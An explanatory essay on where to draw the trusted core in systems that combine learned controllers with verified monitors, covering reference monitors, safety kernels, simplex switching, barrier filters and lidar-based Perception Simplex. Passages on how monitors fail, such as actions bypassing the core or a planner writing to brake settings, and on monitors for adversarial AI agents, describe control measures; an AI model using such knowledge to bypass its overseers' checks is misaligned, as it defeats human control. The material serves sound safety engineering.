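# Where to draw the boundary of the trusted core in systems that mix verified and learned parts

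## What it means for a component to be trusted

In many systems, a component that learned its behaviour from data now makes the decisions, and a smaller, better understood component checks them. A neural network steers a car, and a safety monitor can brake. A language model issues a command to delete a file, and a permission check allows or blocks it. Mathematicians accept proofs that an AI system wrote because a small proof checker has verified every step. Engineers build systems this way because nobody can predict everything a large trained network will do, but people can read a small checker line by line and sometimes prove it correct. They then have to decide which parts must work for the whole system to be safe or secure, and which can fail without harm. Computer security researchers took up this problem in the early 1970s, and most of the vocabulary comes from their work.

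A car might have a learned planner, a neural network that proposes a path several times a second, and a monitor, a short program that can apply the brakes. The monitor compares each proposed path with the distance to whatever lies ahead. The property we want is that the car does not hit a stopped obstacle. For this to hold, the monitor must calculate correctly, its processor must execute instructions faithfully, and the brakes and the wiring that carries the monitor's command to them must work. The sensor must also report roughly the right distance, and the tyres must grip about as well as the calculation assumes. The planner does not have to work, because even if it proposes driving straight into a parked lorry, the car still stops short as long as everything else works.

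The planner also protects the car. On almost every trip it notices the obstacle and stops without the monitor's help, so the monitor could be broken for months before anyone found out. Either part can usually prevent the collision, and the difference between them depends on what the engineer claims. If the engineer promises that the car will not hit a stopped obstacle *whatever the planner does*, that promise cannot rely on the planner and depends entirely on the other parts.

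### Trusted, trustworthy and verified

A learned component is one whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from a written design. A component is trusted for a given property if the argument that the property holds relies on it, so the property can fail if the component fails. The trusted core is the set of components trusted for that property. The boundary separates the core from the components that can misbehave without breaking the property.

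A trusted component is one whose failure can break the security policy, while a trustworthy component is one that won't fail. *What Is Security Engineering?*, the opening chapter of a textbook on the subject, takes these definitions from the US National Security Agency and gives the example of an agency employee who sells secret key material to a foreign diplomat, and who is therefore "trusted but not trustworthy". Safety engineers have a parallel term, the critical component, for one whose failure could lead to an accident. Nobody can establish that a brake or a program won't fail, so a more usable definition is that a component is trustworthy when there is evidence that it will do what the property requires of it.

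Being trusted and being trustworthy are separate properties. A planner that has run for ten years without a fault may be quite trustworthy and still sit outside the trusted core. *Right to History* (2026) gives an example of a component that is trusted before it is fully verified. It describes a kernel, a small central program that limits and records what AI agents do on a computer. The paper's first listed assumption is that the kernel's code correctly implements the design, and machine-checked verification is left to future work. There is already some evidence for the assumption, since the kernel is written in Rust, which rules out whole classes of memory errors. But the system relies fully on the kernel from the first day, while that evidence is still incomplete.

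"Verified" has a narrower meaning than "trustworthy". A component is verified when someone has proved, by mathematics or exhaustive analysis, that it meets a specification under stated assumptions. The specification states precisely what the core must guarantee. The proof shows that the program meets this specification, and it accounts for physical conditions only through the assumptions. For example, a brake controller whose proof assumes dry asphalt is still verified when the car is on ice, but it is no longer trustworthy because the assumption is false.

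Whether a component is trusted depends on the property being guaranteed. If the property is that the car arrives on time, the core also includes the planner, the map and the motor, because the planner has to find a way through traffic, the map has to be right, and the motor has to run. The monitor stays in the core, but now because braking for shadows would make the car late, although that fault never drives the car into a parked lorry. A small core suits properties that rule out particular wrong actions. Rushby (1989) concluded in *Kernels for Safety?* that a system built around a kernel can give rigorous guarantees that certain "faults of commission", or wrong actions by the system, will not occur. A monitor that can only refuse and brake cannot make the car arrive on time, because it cannot make the car leave the garage.

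Whether the model in a language-model agent is trusted also depends on the property in question, so an engineer has to name the property before the question can be answered. *AgentKernel* (2026) places the agent and its model outside the core, because its aim is to constrain an agent that may act as an adversary. *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (2025) concerns, among other things, a business that wants to rely on an agent's output and therefore has to verify which model produced it, which tools the agent used and which other agents took part.

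### The reference monitor

In the early 1970s, the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer, and some of them would write and run their own programs. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) reports a panel's findings on this problem. The panel assumed that a malicious user had legitimate access to the machine and could run any program. This closely resembles the assumption that a learned component may do anything, and it led to a similar design.

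Anderson's study centres on the reference monitor, which controls what programs can access. The permissions can be pictured as a table with a row for each user or program and a column for each file, device or other program. Each cell lists whether that user or program may read, write or execute the item in that column. Whenever a program attempts access, the reference monitor looks up the cell and allows or blocks the attempt. Anderson required the monitor to be tamper-proof so that an attacker could not alter it. It also had to be invoked on every access and be small enough for analysis and tests whose completeness can be assured. In the study's second volume, Anderson wrote more bluntly that being small enough amounts to being capable of proof.

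Because checking must be constant, any programs for which the system suspends the check become part of the security apparatus and must themselves be tamper-proof and small enough to analyse. Anderson applied this rule to a Honeywell mainframe, the HIS 635, and its operating system, GCOS III. The hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory, much as a reference monitor would, but most of the operating system ran with that confinement switched off, so the check was not always in force. The operating system could not qualify as the reference monitor either. With its supporting software, it ran to between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, far too many to analyse completely, and teams of testers had repeatedly broken into it.

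Those break-ins also showed why the panel wanted analysis as well as attempted attacks. Testers who break in reveal a flaw, but Anderson argued that when they fail, the system's security remains unknown, because the result depends on who was on the team. Similarly, driving a long way without a collision doesn't establish that a car is safe, at least if the promise is meant to cover whatever the planner might do next.

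The US Department of Defense's *Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria* (1985), a standard for grading computers by the protection they offered, used a broader term, the "trusted computing base", for all the hardware and software mechanisms that enforce a security policy. Everything outside it "need not be trusted to maintain protection". The standard also relaxed the requirement that the trusted part be small to one of "sufficiently simple organization and complexity", and allowed for systems that could not fully meet even that. If a manufacturer had added protection to an existing system, the base could include much of the machine. Evaluators then had little but test results to rely on, and the system belonged in the lower grades.

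So a trusted core can be very large. It includes everything the system's guarantees depend on, regardless of what the architect's diagram shows, and it may include people. According to the Department of Defense, a trusted computing base also depends on administrators entering the right parameters, such as a user's clearance. An administrator who can undo the protection with a typing error is trusted in this sense, and so is the technician who enters into a car's monitor which tyres are fitted.

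### The argument for a small core

Engineers soon asked whether the idea would carry over from secrets to accidents. Wika and Knight, in *A Safety Kernel Architecture*, proposed a safety kernel that enforces safety policies independently of the application programs, so that engineers need verify only the kernel. Ammann (1994), in *A Safety Kernel For Traffic Light Control*, worked through a full example, using a formal condition that he took from Rushby. Let P be the safety property, for instance that of any two conflicting directions at a junction at least one has a red light. Let op* be the set of all sequences of operations, whether they come from inside the kernel or from outside it. The kernel enforces P if

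∀ α ∈ op* : P(α)

which means that P holds after every sequence of operations α, however perverse. It follows that the kernel must control every variable that P mentions. If software elsewhere could switch a lamp to green, some sequence would break the property.

A moving car needs more than the three demands of 1972. When a computer refuses to open a file, the file stays as it was, and the refusal can wait a millisecond without harm. A car keeps moving while the monitor deliberates. Declining the planner's proposal does not stop it; something else must, and soon. The computer also has the request in front of it, exact to the last bit, whereas the monitor in the car has a measurement of the world. Anderson did set some conditions of this sort aside as assumptions, among them that the system knows for certain who each user is and that the hardware works. For a physical system they have to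 go into the argument itself:

1. Every consequential action passes through the core.
2. The core's information is accurate enough.
3. The core can intervene in time with an action that preserves the property.
4. The property that the core enforces is the one that matters, and the core enforces it correctly.

Therefore the property holds whatever the learned component does.

We can show that the conclusion follows by dividing the drive into short steps. A state is recoverable if the fallback controller, which in this car just brakes in a straight line, can keep the car from hitting the obstacle when it starts from that state. The core's only rule is to pass the planner's action for the next step if the car would touch nothing during that step and end it in a recoverable state, and to brake otherwise.

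Suppose the car is in a recoverable state when a step begins. The core has passed or ordered every action the car takes, since nothing else reaches the wheels (premise 1). If the core passed the planner's action, its forecast was true of the real car and not merely of its model of the car (premise 2), so the step ends in a recoverable state. If the core refused the action, the brakes act soon enough and hard enough (premise 3) that the step still ends in a recoverable state. Both cases rely on the core applying its rule without error, which is half of premise 4. By induction, the car is in a recoverable state at the end of every step of the drive, with no collision along the way. The other half of premise 4 is that avoiding this collision was what mattered.

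The proof does not depend on how the planner chose its action, so it holds even if the planner is broken or under an attacker's control. Security researchers used the same approach in the 1970s for the Bell–LaPadula model, a mathematical account of military secrecy rules. They showed that each permitted operation keeps a secure system secure, so any sequence of those operations must do so too. This induction requires the drive to begin in a recoverable state, which is a case of premise 3, since a monitor switched on two metres from a wall at full speed cannot intervene in time.

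The size of the core matters, even though it isn't in the premises, because all the evidence an engineer has to gather concerns the core, and evidence about small, simple things takes less work to gather and is more convincing. A small core reduces this work only if the engineer has counted everything in it. For example, if a hundred-line monitor takes its list of obstacles from the planner's own vision network, the whole network is in the monitor's core, and the hundred lines are a small part of what needs checking.

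A valid argument doesn't guarantee its conclusion when a premise is false, and each of these four premises can be false in a way that lets a fault in the learned component through. The car may still avoid a crash if the planner behaves well, but its safety then depends on the planner, which the design was meant to prevent.

An action may bypass the core. For example, if the planner can also write to the brake controller's settings, the monitor can order braking without the brakes being applied. For software agents, *Kairos* (2026) explicitly assumes that its monitor controls every channel to the outside. Poor information is just as damaging. A monitor that does not detect a lorry will approve a path that runs into it, and if the monitor and the planner share a sensor, both may well miss the same lorry.

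Even a monitor that detects every hazard may have too little time to prevent a collision. A car travelling at 20 metres per second that decelerates at 8 metres per second squared needs 25 metres to stop. If a wet road halves the deceleration, it needs 50. If the planner ignores an obstacle that comes into view 40 metres ahead, the monitor can stop the car in time on the dry road. On the wet road, the car hits the obstacle at about 9 metres per second, even though the monitor brakes immediately and makes no error.

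Errors in the property itself are harder to notice, because every part can work as its designers intended. Ammann's traffic lights are an example. Existing installations had a separate hardware unit that monitored the lamps and forced the junction into a safe flashing mode when something went wrong. Among other things, it checked that at least 2.6 seconds passed between the end of one green and the start of a conflicting one. The figure had to be low enough to suit any junction. At a junction where the traffic engineer has specified 4 seconds of yellow and 2 seconds of red in all conflicting directions, the safe interval is 6 seconds, but the unit would accept 5.

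Ammann therefore proposed a kernel inside the controller's software, where the junction's own figures are available. The kernel governs the controller's commands but not the lamps, so a short circuit can still light two conflicting greens after a safe sequence of commands. He kept the hardware unit as well.

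## Switching from a learned controller to a verified one

The car avoided the parked lorry because it carried out the planner's action only if it could still stop afterwards, and braked otherwise. This rule is central to the simplex architecture, in which a capable but unverified controller runs the system as long as a simpler, verified one could still take over safely. Researchers have since changed most parts of the design. In some versions the fallback controller needs no verification, and in others the monitor slightly adjusts an unsafe action instead of replacing it. These changes move the boundary of the trusted core, but every version still relies on a model that predicts what the physical system will do next.

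### A simple controller behind a complex one

Simplex began as a way to replace software. *The simplex architecture for safe on-line control system upgrades* (Seto, Krogh and colleagues, 1998) described how to install a new controller while the plant keeps running, and demonstrated the method on a machine that deposits thin films in semiconductor manufacturing. The new controller may perform better than the old one but may also contain errors, so a reliable controller has to be ready to take over. Engineers face much the same problem when the new controller is a neural network.

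Lui Sha, one of the four authors, made the general case in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001). Many engineers believed that diversity makes software robust, for example when several teams write the same program and a vote among the versions' outputs decides the result. Sha questioned this by asking how reliability depends on a program's complexity and on the resources available to develop it.

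*Simplicity to Control Complexity*, a set of lecture slides based on Sha's own, gives the standard reliability function R(t) = e^(−λt), the probability that a program with failure rate λ runs for a time t without failing. Suppose that λ is roughly proportional to the program's complexity divided by the effort spent on it. If a program written with the whole budget completes its mission 90% of the time, then three programs of the same complexity, each written by a separate team with a third of the budget, would each complete it 73% of the time. A majority vote among the three would succeed only 82% of the time, even if their failures were independent. But a program with a tenth of the complexity and half the budget would succeed about 98% of the time. If safety depends on that program alone, the other half of the budget can be spent on performance.

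Sha proposed forward recovery, in which the simple controller starts from wherever the complex one has left the system and steers it somewhere safe. This is necessary because a car can't return to an earlier state the way a database can by undoing a bad transaction. Crenshaw (2008), in a doctoral dissertation that Sha supervised, described simplex as a general technique for combining two algorithms so that the system has the safety of one and the features of the other.

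### The switching rule

A simplex system works in short, fixed periods. At the start of each one, the sensors supply the state x, which for the car is its speed and the gap to the obstacle. The learned controller proposes a command u. The monitor uses a model f of the physical system to predict the next state, f(x, u). The fallback controller follows a fixed law that gives the command β(x) for the current state.

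The safe set S contains every state that does not itself violate the property. It is too generous to switch on, because it includes states in which a collision is already unavoidable. The monitor needs the recoverable set R. Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Simplex Architecture*, define it as the largest set of states that lies inside S and that the system never leaves under the fallback controller:

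x ∈ R ⇒ x ∈ S and f(x, β(x)) ∈ R

The switching rule is to apply u if f(x, u) ∈ R, and β(x) otherwise.

In this notation, the induction from the lorry example takes only a few lines. If the monitor passes u, the next state is in R because the monitor has just checked that it is. If it sends β(x), the next state is in R by the definition of R. A system that starts in R therefore stays there, and R contains only safe states. ∎

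When wind or a slippery road can disturb the system, f gives a set of possible next states, and all of them must lie in R. The model must also rule out a violation between steps.

Engineers rarely know R exactly, but the proof still holds if the monitor uses a smaller set inside R. Every command the monitor passes then leads into R, and the fallback keeps the system there. The proof fails if the estimate includes states outside R, and an estimate that is too small reduces performance because the monitor switches to the fallback unnecessarily. Phan and colleagues list several ways to build the check. The monitor can shrink R by the furthest the state could move in one step, and switch whenever the current state is outside the smaller region. It can also simulate one step or, if the system is uncertain, compute every state reachable within one step.

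### The braking distance

Consider a car travelling at v = 15 m/s towards a stationary obstacle. The monitor makes a decision every τ = 0.2 s. The planner can accelerate at no more than a = 3 m/s², and the fallback controller brakes at b = 6 m/s². Once the monitor has passed a command, it cannot intervene until the next period, so it has to assume that the planner will accelerate as hard as possible until then. During that time the car travels vτ + ½aτ² and reaches a speed of v + aτ. It then needs (v + aτ)²/2b to stop. The monitor must therefore switch unless the gap g satisfies

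g > vτ + ½aτ² + (v + aτ)²/2b

With these numbers the right-hand side is 3 + 0.06 + 20.28, or about 23.3 m.

A monitor that compares the gap only with the braking distance from the current speed, v²/2b = 18.75 m, can switch too late. With a gap of 19 m, it would let the planner continue. If the planner then accelerated fully for 0.2 s, the car would be 15.9 m from the obstacle and travelling at 15.6 m/s. Even if it braked correctly from that moment on, it would hit the obstacle at about 7 m/s.

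The threshold of 23.3 m covers any command the planner might give. A monitor that reads the proposed command can wait longer before switching. The car needs 21.75 m if the planner proposes to coast and 18.75 m if it proposes full braking. This improves performance, but the monitor must predict the effect of each command correctly, which adds code to the core.

The threshold also depends on the period. At τ = 0.5 s it rises to about 30.6 m, so the learned planner must hand over control seven metres earlier. The formula also assumes that the monitor measures the gap exactly. If the sensor may overstate the gap by half a metre, the threshold must increase by half a metre.

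### Handing control back

In the original simplex design, the fallback controller stayed in charge after a switch until a person re-enabled the other controller. That rule suits a faulty software upgrade, but it is too strict for a learned controller that may make one bad proposal in an hour of good driving. Returning control as soon as the switching condition clears also works poorly, because the controllers can then alternate rapidly at the edge of the recoverable set.

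Phan and colleagues therefore use a stricter condition for returning control. Their simulated rover has a top speed of 0.8 m/s and brakes at 1.6 m/s², so it needs at most 0.2 m to stop. It must stop at least 0.2 m from any obstacle, and the calculation adds another centimetre for obstacles that protrude between two sensor beams. So at top speed the monitor takes over when the predicted clearance falls below 0.41 m. It returns control only at 0.81 m, so the rover can drive for several steps before another switch could be necessary. The exact return threshold doesn't affect safety, because the monitor still checks every command afterwards.

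Their Neural Simplex design also trains the learned controller while the fallback is driving. The network keeps proposing actions, which the system simulates instead of sending to the motors. At each step the system scores the simulated result and updates the network, with a large penalty if the action would have led to an unrecoverable state. In 10,000 runs among fixed obstacles, the monitor intervened in 456, which gave 70,974 steps of retraining. The researchers then tested the network without its monitor from 1,000 starting points. Before retraining, it proposed an unrecoverable action in 100 of these runs and reached the target in 865. After retraining, it proposed an unrecoverable action in 8 and reached the target in 970. Three million more samples of ordinary training helped less, probably because retraining concentrates on situations the rover meets.

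The second case study was a simulated artificial pancreas, which gives insulin to people with type 1 diabetes. A controller cannot undo an overdose, so the fallback can only turn off the pump, and the monitor has to act before blood sugar is low. Phan and colleagues deliberately undertrained the network. Of the first 400 runs, 250 triggered a switch and retraining, and none of the remaining 9,600 did. Tested alone, the original network reached an unrecoverable state in all 1,000 runs, and the retrained one in none.

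The learned controller stays outside the trusted core, so retraining can change it, even for the worse, without affecting the guarantee. However, the results don't justify removing the monitor, because the retrained rover still failed 8 times in 1,000 on the obstacles it had trained on. How the training treats rejected actions also matters, since networks that learned only from the monitor's corrected actions failed every test without the monitor.

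### Checking a plan instead of proving a controller

For simple, linear systems, engineers can calculate a fallback controller and its recoverable set directly. For most other systems there is no general method, and a verified fallback may be the hardest part to build. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) removes the need to verify the fallback, which can be another neural network and can make mistakes.

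In each period, the learned controller proposes a command, and the fallback adds further commands meant to bring the system to safety. For the car, the plan might be to accelerate for one period, brake fully for thirteen, and then hold the brakes on. The monitor simulates the plan from the current state. If the system would stay safe throughout the plan, and indefinitely afterwards if the last command were repeated, the monitor stores the plan and carries out its first command. If not, or if the simulation takes too long, the monitor discards the plan and carries out the next command from the plan it stored earlier.

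The proof is again by induction. At the start, the monitor holds one plan that is permanently safe. It replaces the stored plan only with one it has found permanently safe from the current state. After it carries out the first command of a plan, the rest of that plan is permanently safe from the resulting state. The monitor therefore always has a safe plan to follow, whatever either controller proposes.

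Classic simplex needs a proof, before the car is used, that the fallback works from every state in the recoverable set. Here the monitor only has to establish that one plan works from one state. A proof checker has the same advantage when it accepts a proof from an untrusted program, because checking a particular answer is easier than showing that its source is always right. The drawbacks are that the checking now happens while the system is moving and that the monitor contains a simulator.

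A monitor that rejected every new plan would also satisfy this theorem, but the learned controller would never be in control. Mehmood and colleagues therefore also proved that the learned controller is always in control if every command it gives is recoverable, the fallback finds a safe plan whenever one exists, and the monitor accepts every safe plan. Real fallbacks and monitors fall short of these conditions, so designers need to measure how often they interrupt the learned controller.

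*The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Multi-Agent CPS*, by Sheikhi, Mehmood and colleagues, reports simulations in which robots start around a circle and have to cross to the opposite side without coming closer than 1.7 units to each other. In a run with twelve robots, the monitor rejected ten plans, and all the robots reached their targets with a minimum separation of 1.724. But a single conflict made every robot revert to the stored plan, which sent them all outwards. They would start again, meet another conflict and turn back. Over repeated trials with thirteen or more robots, none reached its target within 200 steps. The researchers then changed the monitor to put robots back on the stored plan one at a time until the combination was safe. With thirteen robots, 94% now arrived, and with sixteen, 59%. The safety guarantee was the same before and after the change,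 so it gave little indication of whether the robots would reach their targets.

In the other study, F-16 aircraft fly across a circle towards each other. The fallback uses neural networks that compress an existing collision-avoidance system, which engineers had mostly analysed for two aircraft. When three aircraft relied on these networks directly, two came within 175 feet of each other, and anything under 500 feet counts as a near collision. With the monitor set to require 1,500 feet, the smallest separation was 1,602 feet. Fifteen aircraft, with 240 state variables in total, also crossed safely. With four aircraft, both versions were safe, but the networks alone kept the aircraft 5,342 feet apart and the monitored system only 1,600, so the monitor allowed much straighter flight.

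The fifteen aircraft came within 1,500.5 feet of each other, half a foot above the limit, in a simulation that used the same deterministic model as the monitor. A gust of wind would use up that margin. The monitor can allow for uncertainty by computing all the states that a plan might lead to, which took about two milliseconds for seven robots. However, a stored plan is a fixed list of commands that doesn't react to errors, so the range of possible states widens with time and fewer plans pass the monitor's check.

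Speed is also a concern for the aircraft. The simulator ran about 55 times faster than real time for each aircraft. A laptop simulating fifteen aircraft one after another would need more than five seconds to check twenty seconds of flight, but the controllers make a new decision every two seconds. Separate processors could share the work, but the monitor would then be a substantial computer system.

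### Correcting an action instead of replacing it

Switching is abrupt. If the planner proposes a speed slightly too high, the fallback brakes as hard as it can, which may itself endanger the passengers or the car behind. A filter instead changes the proposed action only as much as safety requires.

A shield is a program that engineers generate from a formal safety rule and a finite model of the system's states and actions. It replaces any action that would break the rule. This works well for a machine with a modest number of states. A car's speed and position vary continuously, so its engineers would first have to divide them into a finite number of cells and show that the cells faithfully represent the car's behavior.

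Control barrier functions handle continuous systems directly. The engineer finds a function h(x) that is zero or positive on a set of safe states and negative outside it. When the learned controller proposes u_L, the filter applies the command u that solves

minimise ‖u − u_L‖² subject to ḣ(x, u) ≥ −αh(x)

where ḣ is the rate at which h changes under the command u and α is a positive constant. Far from the edge of the set, h is large and the constraint hardly matters. At the edge h is zero, so the constraint forbids any further decrease and the system cannot leave the set.

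For the car, a suitable function is h = g − v²/2b, the distance that would remain in front of the car if it braked now. The constraint then limits the acceleration to at most b(αh/v − 1). With α = 1 per second and a gap of 30 m, h is 11.25 m and the car must brake at 1.5 m/s² or more, whatever the planner commands. At a gap of 18.75 m, the car must brake fully, at 6 m/s². The switching monitor would not have intervened at 30 m and would have braked fully at 23.3 m. The filter intervenes earlier and more gently. If the planner commands full acceleration, the filter begins to limit it at a gap of about 41 m. A larger α makes the correction later and sharper.

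The car's filter always has a solution because it never requires more than full braking. In other systems, limits on the actuators or conflicting constraints can leave the filter with no permissible command, as Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) point out in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*. If the system's response is not a simple linear function of the command, the optimisation also becomes much harder to finish within a fixed time. Small fluctuations near the edge of the set can turn the constraint on and off rapidly, which wears out the actuators. Finding h also remains difficult for nonlinear systems with limited controls.

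Another way to soften the switch is to average the two controllers' commands, giving the fallback more weight as danger increases. But an average of two safe commands can be unsafe. If the planner steers left around a tree and the fallback steers right, the averaged command steers straight into it. Jäger and colleagues consider such blends difficult to certify, partly for this reason.

Barrier-based Simplex combines switching with barrier functions. It uses a barrier function to prove that the fallback controller is safe, and automatically derives the switching condition from the same function. Its designers approximate how the function can change over the next period, which gives the monitor a formula it can evaluate with little computation. They tested it on a detailed simulation of a microgrid, a small local electricity grid, controlled by a neural network. The system remained safe even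 when an attacker manipulated the neural network.

The designs differ in what their guarantees rely on. All of them also need working sensors, actuators and computers.

| Design | The guarantee relies on | What may be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Classic simplex | The monitor, the fallback controller, the model of the physical system and a recoverable starting state | The learned controller |
| Neural Simplex | The same parts as classic simplex | The learned controller, before and after retraining |
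| Black-Box Simplex | The monitor with its simulator, the model and one safe plan for the starting state | Both controllers |
| Shield | The finite model, the safety rule and the program that enforces it | The learned controller |
| Barrier filter | The barrier function, the model and an optimiser that finishes in time | The learned controller |

It is hard to take the model out of the second column, because every design must predict a command's effect before carrying it out. Some researchers have tried to learn this part too. Ferreira and Krogh (1998), in *Switching Controllers Based on Neural Networks Estimates of Stability Regions*, trained networks to estimate which states a controller could stabilise and used them in the switching rule, which puts the networks in the trusted core.

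### Simplex on real machines

In *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) recommend simplex as the runtime layer for robots and vehicles that use large general-purpose models. They argue for putting explicit boundaries around such a model instead of trying to make it the trusted core. Two recent implementations with smaller networks show how running on actual hardware affects the proof.

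In *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025) used a neural network to balance a Furuta pendulum, a rod that swings freely at the end of a motor-driven arm. The network ran under Linux. The monitor, the fallback controller, and all the sensing and motor control ran under a small real-time operating system on the same chip. A hypervisor, which divides a computer into isolated parts, kept the two operating systems separate, so it is also in the trusted core.

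The monitor represents the recoverable set as an ellipsoid, {x : xᵀPx < 1}, where x contains the two angles and their speeds and the matrix P fixes the ellipsoid's shape. It switches to the fallback when xᵀPx reaches 1 and returns control when the value falls below 0.1. This calculation took at most 0.4 microseconds in 10,000 samples, while the round trip through the neural network took up to 3,976 of the 4,000 microseconds available. An occasional late command from Linux is not necessarily dangerous, because the monitor also switches when no new command has arrived.

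However, the monitor checks the current state instead of the predicted one. Nesti and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee requires a prediction one step ahead, and say they left it out because computing time was short and their ellipsoid was well inside the true recoverable set. In the braking example, this is like using 18.75 m instead of 23.3 m and hoping that the real brakes are better than the calculation assumes. They sampled the edge of the ellipsoid with the model's parameters varied by 5% and found no unrecoverable state, and the problem never arose in their experiments. These results are reasonable evidence for the pendulum, but they are used in place of a step of the proof.

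They also built a rover with a camera and a laser scanner. Its protected side ran Linux too, in a reduced form without internet access, because the rover needed existing drivers and robotics software. The monitor's rules may be short, but the trusted core also includes an operating system far larger than Anderson's panel would have considered small enough to analyse.

Jäger and colleagues kept the prediction and tested how reliable it was. Their delivery robot had to stay within 1 m of a path. Before the robot moved, they computed the positions and headings from which each of two fallback controllers could recover, with separate results for different path curvatures. This took about 100 minutes per controller. While the robot was driving, the monitor only had to look up the regions that applied to the path ahead, which took 0.028 ms on average and 4.13 ms at worst in a 50 ms control period.

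The researchers then made the active controller steer the wrong way to test whether the monitor caught it. In a simulation that used the same equations as the proof, predicting one step ahead was enough, and the robot never strayed more than 0.982 m across four sets of 1,000 runs. In a more realistic simulation with wheel slip and sensor noise, the same rule let it stray by up to 3.3 m. On the real robot, the largest deviation was 11.4 m. The proof was correct, but its equations left out the physical robot's slip and delays, so the monitor classified some states as recoverable when they were not.

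They responded by predicting further ahead. With ten steps and both fallback controllers available, the real robot still left the permitted corridor in some tests. With fifteen steps, it stayed within 0.69 m. A longer prediction acts like a longer reaction period in the braking formula. For the car at 15 m/s, predicting fifteen 50 ms steps ahead instead of one would raise the threshold from 19.9 m to 36.9 m, so the planner would lose control 17 m earlier on every approach.

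Finally, they let a neural network that had learned from a human driver steer the robot around an urban test track, with a prediction of twelve steps. In three runs the robot never strayed more than 0.41 m from the path, and the fallback took over about once per run, for roughly a second at most. Three runs give little evidence about rare failures, and the prediction length was chosen by experiment, so the original theorem no longer covers it. Jäger and colleagues suggest including wheel slip, actuator delay and acceleration limits in the calculation made beforehand, so that the proof would cover the margin again.

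## What the monitor can see

The switching rule predicts the state that a command would lead to, so the monitor needs the car's current state. It has only an estimate of that state, which in a self-driving car a neural network usually produces from cameras, radar or lidar (which measures distances with laser pulses). The second premise of the argument, that the core's information is accurate enough, is then a claim about the accuracy of a neural network's estimate.

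The car from the last section is travelling at 15 m/s, and its monitor brakes unless the gap is more than 23.3 m. If the true gap is 22 m but the detector reports 24 m, the monitor lets the planner continue. If the planner then accelerates fully for 0.2 s, the car will be 18.9 m from the obstacle and travelling at 15.6 m/s. It now needs 20.3 m to stop, so even if the monitor brakes at once, the car hits the obstacle at about 4 m/s. The monitor's code met its specification throughout. The detector caused the failure, so it is in the trusted core, even if the architecture diagram groups it with the planner.

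If the detector never overstates the gap by more than 2 m, the engineer can add that bound to the threshold, which becomes 25.3 m. The monitor then brakes as soon as it reads 24 m, and the car stops with 3.25 m to spare. The bound can also grow with distance. If the detector may overstate a gap by 5% plus 10 cm, the monitor has to brake at any reading below 24.6 m. If the detector understates the gap, the car only brakes early.

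Allowing a margin for error in the distance to an obstacle doesn't help if the detector misses the obstacle altogether. The monitor then has no distance to correct and calculates as if the road were empty. With a margin large enough to cover this error, the monitor would treat every empty road as blocked, and the car would never move.

Misses of this kind have preceded fatal crashes. *Perception Simplex* (Bansal, Kim and colleagues, 2022) reviewed four fatal crashes of cars under automated control for which investigators had published reports. In three, the system did not detect what was in the car's path: a truck, a white semi-trailer and a crash attenuator (the cushion in front of a roadside barrier). In the fourth, the Uber crash in Tempe, Arizona, the system ignored a pedestrian after changing its classification of her.

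### A second, simpler detector

Bansal, Lui Sha and colleagues applied the simplex idea to perception. In their design, ordinary driving software (Baidu's Apollo) drives the car and finds obstacles with neural networks. A separate safety layer checks the lidar data with a simpler algorithm and brakes if it finds an obstacle in the car's way that the networks missed.

The algorithm can be simple because avoiding a collision requires little information about the obstacles. It does not need to distinguish a lorry from a cow, or find where one obstacle ends and the next begins, as long as the car stays out of the whole area they cover. Height matters only if the car might fit underneath. The algorithm can also ignore anything completely hidden behind a nearer obstacle, since the car would have to hit the nearer one first.

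A rotating lidar has a vertical stack of lasers, each at a fixed angle, and each laser measures the distance to the first thing it hits. The Depth Clustering algorithm works up the stack and calculates the slope of the line between each point and the one below it. On a flat road the slope is about 0°, and on the back of a lorry it is 90°. When the slope changes by more than a threshold, here 10°, the algorithm marks that point and every point above it as an obstacle.

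Because the rule is geometric, Bansal and colleagues could prove when it works. Suppose that two neighbouring lasers hit an upright obstacle and the ones below them hit flat road. The slope is 0° along the road and 90° between the two points on the obstacle. The line from the last point on the road to the first point on the obstacle has some slope α in between. The slope therefore changes by α and then by 90° − α. These add up to 90°, so at least one of them is 45° or more, and the algorithm must mark the obstacle. ∎

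Under these conditions, any obstacle tall enough for two lasers to hit is therefore always detected. The researchers derived another condition for obstacles that only one laser hits, and extended the analysis to sloping surfaces, raised obstacles, hills and measurement noise. For the main lidar on Waymo's cars, the minimum detectable height stayed below half a metre throughout the sensor's 75 m range.

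This gives the car a speed limit. If every obstacle of the required height shows up by the time it is a distance D away, the car can stop for it at any speed below

v_max = √(b²L² + 2bD) − bL

where b is the braking deceleration and L is the delay before the brakes act. This is the braking formula solved for speed, with the speed held constant during the delay. For their simulated car, which brakes at 7.5 m/s², Bansal and colleagues calculated a limit of 17.71 m/s, or about 64 km/h. Working backwards, D is only about 21 m, although the simulated lidar has a range of 100 m. Further away, its widely spaced lasers are no longer certain to reveal the back of a saloon car, which they took to be 0.75 m high. They also assumed a delay of 10 milliseconds, but by their own timings the safety layer's computations could take 48 in the worst case, which would lower the limit to about 17.4 m/s.

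The researchers tested the algorithm on recordings that Waymo, the robotaxi company, has released to researchers. In 16 scenes, all in clear weather, the labels marked 7,565 obstacles that posed a risk of collision and were not too close for the main lidar. An automatic comparison matched 7,402 of these. The researchers inspected the other 163 by hand and concluded that in 153 the label was too large or out of place, and that in 10 the algorithm had split one vehicle into several boxes. They found no missed obstacles. But the count includes the same objects in successive frames, and all ten splits involved a single vehicle, so this is weaker evidence about rare failures than 7,565 separate obstacles would be.

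In simulation, a vehicle in the car's path was removed from the networks' output at various speeds and starting distances. Below 17.71 m/s, the car with the safety layer had the same results as an ideal car that braked from the start. Above that speed, it crashed more often than the ideal car.

The guarantee depends on the laser pulses returning to the sensor. A very dark or transparent surface may not return them, and by the researchers' rule of thumb, haze cuts the range tenfold and dense fog a hundredfold. A lidar that normally reaches 75 m would then reach 7.5 m or 0.75 m. The car can slow down to match, but only if it has a measure of its lidar's current range, and Bansal and colleagues leave that measurement to other work. The proof covers only the step that separates obstacles from the road. Later steps group the points and filter out false alarms, and the guarantee would fail if they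 discarded a real obstacle.

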